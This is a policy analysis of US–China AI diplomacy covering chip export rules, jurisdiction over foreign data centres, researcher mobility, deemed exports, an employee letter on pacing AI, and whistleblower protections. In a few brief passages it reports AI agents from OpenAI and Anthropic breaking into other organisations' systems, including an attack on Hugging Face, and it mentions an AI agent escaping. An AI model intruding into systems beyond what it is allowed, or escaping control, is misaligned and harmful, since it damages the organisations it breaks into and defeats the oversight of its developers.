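The rule covers chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign operator needs US permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese company on this scale. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

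Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, whatever the chips are for. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports to the Commerce Department. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US companies get no exception from the limit on renting to Chinese customers. Microsoft could install chips in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent a thousand of them to ByteDance for training a chatbot. ByteDance could still rent chips only to recommend videos to users, because the rule allows systems that only recommend products or content.

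The rule may not survive a lawsuit, because the department previously treated remote access as outside its powers, and Congress still hasn't passed the bill that would extend those powers to cover it.

The rule both helps and hinders verification. Data centre operators that refuse to say who their customers are will find it hard to buy chips, so US officials will probably learn more about who uses them. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also abolishes a programme that approved trusted data centres in advance. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reported when the programme began in 2024 that applicants had to accept inspections by US officials. By abolishing it, the US has given up an existing way to inspect private data centres abroad.

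### A training run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a US developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi. A local company owns the data centre, a US cloud provider runs the servers, and an Emirati state fund has paid part of the cost. This example resembles a real project, in which G42 is building a data centre on the Abu Dhabi campus for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

| Party | What it can do | Who can give it orders |
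|---|---|---|
| Local owner | Cut the power, admit visitors | The UAE |
| US cloud provider | Close the developer's account, supply usage records | The United States, and the UAE for any local subsidiary |
| US developer | Stop the run, delete or move the model, explain how it works | The United States, and the UAE for staff and business there |
| State fund | Refuse to pay for more | The UAE |

The UAE and the United States could both order a halt to the training run. The UAE could do it most simply, by telling the owner to cut the power. That might not end the run, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and could resume from the latest copy in another country. The United States could order the developer to stop everywhere.

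US officials may have more legal power over a training run in Abu Dhabi than over the same run in Texas. Export law doesn't cover what American engineers do at home, but a developer that sends its software and partly trained model to the UAE is exporting them. The Commerce Department could try to require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The president could also declare a national emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him prohibit many transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. An Emirati landlord and a state fund would have such an interest. The developer might challenge either order, but it would have a weaker case than a company that trained entirely at home.

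The November rule would not stop this run, because it targets computing for companies from China and similar countries. Withholding chips would work too slowly, because the data centre already has the chips it needs. Paying part of the costs would not entitle the state fund to halt the run unless its contract gave it that right.

Nobody would have to declare the run to China, and no general federal law would require the developer to declare it to the US government. The developer would have to notify the European Commission if the run was big enough and the developer planned to sell the model in Europe.

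A US–Chinese agreement could easily fail to cover the run. If each government promised to declare large training runs on its own territory, neither would have to declare one in Abu Dhabi, and developers would have a reason to train there. If each promised to declare runs by companies headquartered in its country, the United States would have to declare the run wherever the servers were. Companies can move their headquarters, as Manus did, so the agreement should also cover a company's foreign subsidiaries and anyone who trains a model on its behalf. The November rule already does something similar by taking into account the company that will get the model, not only the data centre's direct customer.

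Foreign inspectors would need the UAE's permission to enter the country, the owner's cooperation to see the building, and the developer's or cloud provider's cooperation to see records of the run. If the inspectors were Chinese, the developer might also need a US export licence before showing them anything technical. The UAE could let inspectors count the chips over US objections, but it could not give them a useful explanation of the model.

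US officials could get some of the records without a visit. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US cloud provider must hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant or other legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. That law was written for criminal investigations, so Congress would have to extend it before officials could use it for routine checks on an agreement with China.

There is a precedent for inspections in a third country. Some of the US missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty were in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and the United States signed a separate agreement with those five countries that allowed Soviet inspectors onto the bases. It could negotiate a similar agreement with the UAE, which has a strong reason to accept because it wants US chips. But the US government owned the missiles, whereas for inspections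 in Abu Dhabi it would also need the cooperation of a landlord, a cloud provider and a developer.

### Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite things

Chinese officials have wanted to talk about chips since the 2024 Geneva meeting, so easier access to chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for limits on AI. US companies disagree about whether it should make that offer.

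Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad, and it called the Biden administration's worldwide chip rules "unprecedented and misguided", as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In August 2025 the White House said Nvidia would get licences to sell its H20 chip in China and pay the US government 15 percent of the revenue, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. That December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider licence applications case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of those to US customers.

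Anthropic wants stricter chip controls, and argued in May 2026 that these and other measures could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028. Tang and Hu (2026) replied in a Chinese state newspaper article, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, that the company was protecting its own profits.

Anthropic has also turned away customers. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other unsupported countries. AFP's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) reports an executive's estimate that this would cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $200 million would be about 4 percent of the $4.6 billion it earned in 2025, a real sacrifice but one the company could afford.

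Each company's advice suits its business. Nvidia can sell chips to both US and Chinese developers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but negotiators should expect both companies to lobby hard over any deal involving chips. If China offered to declare its largest training runs in exchange for more H200s, Nvidia would urge the White House to accept. Anthropic might object even though it has called for verification, because the chips would help its competitors immediately and the declarations might prove useless.

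The 15 percent payment made the US position harder to defend, because a chip that is too dangerous to sell to China is no safer when the Treasury gets a share of the price. In August, Yuyuan Tantian demanded that Washington separate security threats from commercial competition, and Chinese negotiators could cite the Nvidia deal as evidence that it doesn't.

Beijing may also want Nvidia's chips less than Nvidia hopes. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese developers want the best chips they can get today, but the government also wants them to buy from Huawei. An offer of older Nvidia chips might therefore win few concessions.

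Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 11. According to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), the company's filing gave no reason. Three days earlier, the board had announced an investigation into press reports, which remain allegations, that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The new chip rule came out five days after he left, but officials had been arguing over such a rule for some time, so it is hard to say how much his departure mattered.

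The argument was mostly between the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained of delays at Commerce under Howard Lutnick, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. When the rule appeared, Commerce announced that it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent also leads the US side in the AI dialogue, so the official asking China to cooperate on AI safety also pushed to cut off its computing power. He is well placed to trade access to computing power for cooperation on safety, if Trump lets him. But Chinese officials will probably be more likely to suspect that his safety proposals are partly meant to slow China down.

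China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17 and complained that the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The complaint about jurisdiction, that Washington is regulating business between China and other countries, has some merit. A Malaysian company that rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer now needs US permission. If the US government claims this much power over data centres abroad, it will struggle to argue that it can't control its own developers.

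Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer ones have overtaken them, according to HeadTopics. A Chinese negotiator should be cautious about relying on this, because Trump has two years left in office and Democrats in the next Congress are expected to press for stricter controls.

### Do commercial ties make agreements safer?

A more hopeful view is that two countries that trade heavily have a reason to keep their promises, because both have a lot to lose from a quarrel. Recent events partly support this view. China threatened to retaliate against the chip rule, but Xi still welcomed Trump to Shenzhen the next day. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought Beijing wanted to protect a trade truce that runs until January 10, 2027. One of them, Alicia Garcia Herrero of the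 investment bank Natixis, advised China not to reimpose its controls on rare earths, metals that many US manufacturers need, because doing so would destroy the truce.

However, these ties mostly involve metals, farm goods and ordinary manufacturing. In frontier AI, the two countries have been cutting ties. Leading US developers don't offer their services in China, Americans can't invest in the most advanced Chinese developers, and the November rule shuts Chinese companies out of many foreign data centres. A Chinese developer that secretly broke an AI agreement would have little US business to lose. Its government could lose a great deal of trade, but only if somebody found out and Washington was willing to damage its own economy in response.

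Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that trade discourages conflict when leaders expect it to continue, but can encourage conflict when they expect to lose it. Japan depended on US oil in 1941, and the US embargo that summer helped persuade its leaders to attack before their reserves ran out. The comparison with chips is loose, since China has its own manufacturers and neither country is close to war over H200s. But if Chinese leaders expect Washington to keep tightening its controls whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions on AI to keep their access to US chips.

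Commercial ties would help more if an agreement specified each side's benefits and the conditions for losing them. The United States could, for example, raise the limit on H200 shipments from 50 percent of US volume to 75 percent if China declared its large training runs, and lower it again if China stopped. Nvidia would then have a financial reason to want China to comply, and Chinese developers who needed the chips would have a reason to press their government to do so. Anthropic would still object, and reasonably, because the United States could stop future shipments but could not take back chips China had already bought.

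## How do staff who cross borders affect the talks?

People, money and chips move between the US and Chinese AI industries. Many researchers at US companies and universities first studied in China, and some people who studied in the United States now run Chinese developers. People with ties to both countries could help the two governments understand each other, or give each a reason to suspect the other of stealing.

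### Where do leading researchers train and work?

Frontier developers don't publish figures on where their staff studied, so the best evidence comes from data on people who publish at AI conferences. The Paulson Institute, a US think tank, sampled 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to where the author came from, and repeated the study for 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is the source for most of the figures below, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* is the source for the 38 percent.

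| Share of leading researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |

By 2022, more of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had graduated from Chinese universities than from US ones, a reversal from 2019, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The samples include professors and students as well as company staff, and frontier developers now keep much of their best work secret, so the share of researchers from Chinese universities at OpenAI or Anthropic could be higher or lower.

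Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the group is so small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from about 79 to 92 percent.

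Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. These figures imply a drop of only about 45 percent before that final year. They cover all nationalities, and Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, examined the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, including most of the 80 who had once had a US affiliation. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that Chinese researchers stay, because Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, while Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in the United States.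 Neither sample gives an overall rate of return.

Even a few people who return can matter a great deal. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

### When showing a colleague a model counts as exporting it

US export rules also apply when an engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, and that permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign.

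Suppose a technology needs a licence for China but not for Canada. A Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa could not see it without a licence. A Chinese citizen with a green card could, and so could an engineer born in Beijing who later became a Canadian citizen. The rule is easy to apply, but citizenship and immigration status are a crude way to identify spies.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter that restored their access to Mythos. The letter covered "Anthropic's foreign national employees" without separating Chinese citizens from British ones. This suggests that officials did not see the staff as the main danger.

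The legal case for restricting some of these employees was nevertheless stronger than the case for restricting customers, because some engineers handle the model's weights, while customers only send questions and receive answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest fit for export law. He also warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that had alarmed the government. If it lasted, it would make foreign engineers very hard to recruit.

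Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, feared that the order could send Chinese-born researchers back to China, according to Fortune (2026). The order probably didn't last long enough to make many of them leave, but foreign staff learned from it that a single letter could take away their access to their own work.

Companies that only use the models have the same problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises them that a deemed export can occur when a foreign employee or contractor accesses a controlled model through an internal tool.

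These rules could hinder the incident channel. If a US company's agents broke into a Chinese network, the person best able to read the logs and explain them in Chinese might be a Chinese citizen on the company's staff. An order like the one in June would bar her from using the model she was investigating.

### Chinese researchers who need permission to travel

Unlike the US government, which mostly restricts what foreigners may see, the Chinese government restricts its own experts' travel. In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some of them needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources.

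Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. It now also restricts people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whom officials choose for their individual importance rather than their rank. In September the restrictions spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) also reports new rules, in force since September 15, on banning people from leaving the country during investigations into possible threats to China's technological security.

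The travel limits let Beijing control which Chinese engineers can meet foreigners, in both official and private talks. A Chinese engineer who wants to attend a technical workshop in Geneva may now have to convince a government department that the trip is worthwhile. The limits may be unrelated to the apparent absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI from the Security Council meeting in September.

Such limits could also alarm the other side. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. US analysts could draw a similar conclusion if a Chinese laboratory's researchers suddenly stopped appearing at conferences, even if Chinese officials had kept them home only for fear that Meta would hire them.

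### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signer list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

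The letter's signers warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a request for help building the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary. The letter did not specify the tools or ask for an immediate pause.

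Their employers agreed readily. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on such tools, in a statement thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Center for American Progress quoted Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Axios reported that Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden". But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted a formal pause. Both had stopped some training that summer after their models broke into other organisations' systems, and largely resumed it after improving their safeguards.

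Treasury Secretary Bessent was less receptive. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he told an audience on September 8. The letter had not requested a pause. His objection was a good reason to build the tools it did request, because he could not know whether Chinese developers had paused without a way to check.

Employees have changed company policy before. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. Early in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were then negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had refused. Staff can threaten to leave, but the threat is weaker when every likely employer is in the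 same race.

The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" are somewhat more credible because many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. For US negotiators, they are also a domestic group that already favours an agreement, like the minorities Putnam found behind the 1978 Bonn deal. Engineers at DeepSeek could hardly publish a similar letter to Xi. Chinese officials can therefore read what worries the people who build US models, while US officials have to guess what Chinese engineers think.

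### What did the Pugwash scientists achieve?

During the Cold War, scientists from rival countries held private meetings on nuclear weapons. The first took place in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 participants from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, makes the strongest case that such contacts changed policy. In 1964 American scientists argued at a Pugwash meeting in India that defences against missiles would make the other side build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defences to President Johnson. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited missile defences.

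Evangelista gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists who picked up the argument abroad and repeated it to officials at home. The Soviet government also had other motives, since its defences worked poorly and the United States had begun to build its own. The scientists probably gave Soviet leaders a respectable reason for a decision that was already becoming attractive.

They had less success with nuclear tests. At a 1962 meeting in London, US and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground explosions and reduce the need for visits by inspectors. That December, Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea and offered two or three inspections a year. He believed Americans had privately signalled that this would be enough, but the Kennedy administration wanted more. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests. An OpenAI engineer who speculated over dinner about what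 Washington might accept could easily cause a similar misunderstanding.

*Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection edited by Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, describes how governments also watched the meetings closely. Soviet delegates needed permission to attend, much as top Chinese AI researchers do now. They could still be useful, because a scientist whom the Kremlin trusted could take an argument to people who would never have listened to a dissident. But Chinese scientists stopped attending in the early 1960s and did not return until 1985, so the contact was missing during some of the years when it might have helped most.

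A later project, outside Pugwash, may be a better precedent for AI engineers. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed American seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The project showed that Soviet officials would tolerate foreign monitoring equipment on their soil, a year before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed inspectors in. US and Chinese engineers could similarly test a way of checking a training run, using a small model that nobody considers dangerous.

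AI companies' staff would start with more in common than the physicists at Pugwash did. Since 2018, Americans and Chinese have written AI papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries, according to an alphaXiv study described by The Lowdown Blog (2025). However, AI staff may own shares in their employers, whereas most of the Pugwash physicists did not own shares in a missile company.

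### Who would report a breach?

Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wanted ordinary citizens to help verify nuclear disarmament. He proposed that a treaty require every country to give its people a legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. The idea suits AI quite well because many of a company's employees can see what it is training, which satellites can't detect.

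Current law protects only some of them:

- **California.** SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
- **The US government.** A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the country.
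- **The European Union.** Since August 2026, its general whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

These protections would not cover reports of many breaches of an agreement with China. If Trump promised Xi that no US company would train a model above a certain size, and Congress never wrote that limit into law, a company that exceeded it would not break any statute. To be protected, an engineer who reported the company would need to show that the model was also a catastrophic danger.

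Foreign staff take a greater risk when they speak up. An engineer on the usual US work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Staff may also keep quiet to protect their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after the press reported it.

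An employee also can't safely report a breach to the government that would most want to know. US law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to US officials or a lawyer to report a crime. It doesn't protect someone who tells the Chinese embassy, and prosecutors might call that economic espionage. A DeepSeek engineer who contacted US officials would face at least as much danger under China's counter-espionage law.

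Reports would go to the employee's own government, which might prefer to suppress them. An agreement could require each government to pass on credible reports, or let employees contact a joint body without committing a crime. China's State Council endorsed whistleblowing by company insiders in 2019 to help domestic regulators. Letting a Chinese engineer report to a body that included Americans would be a much bigger step.

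### Leaks and shared understanding

The fear of leaks has some basis. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI technology while he was secretly involved with Chinese companies.

But suspicion has often gone beyond the evidence. The Lowdown Blog supports fears about Chinese staff by citing a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, but that case proves little about employees. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many prosecutions of Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Suspicion can also drive staff away. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a researcher who left Anthropic over what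 he called its "anti-China statements".

Keeping Chinese staff out would not stop the flow of knowledge. A company can distil a US model over the internet without employing a spy. Much of what returning researchers take home is ordinary expertise they acquired legally, such as what Yang learned during a doctorate.

Researchers who cross borders can help diplomacy, but only to a limited extent. Two former classmates, one now at OpenAI and the other at DeepSeek, may agree within minutes on how an AI agent escaped, but neither can promise anything on behalf of a government. They may not even talk, because each would worry about how investigators at home would interpret the call.

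Researchers who cross borders are more likely to help with narrow technical work, such as incident logs and testing methods, than to create trust between the United States and China. Each government could name perhaps 20 engineers in advance for that work. The United States would license the subjects they could discuss, China would approve their travel, and neither would treat the contact itself as suspicious. If China would not let even those 20 travel, or the United States would not license their conversations, negotiators would learn early to expect little technical cooperation.
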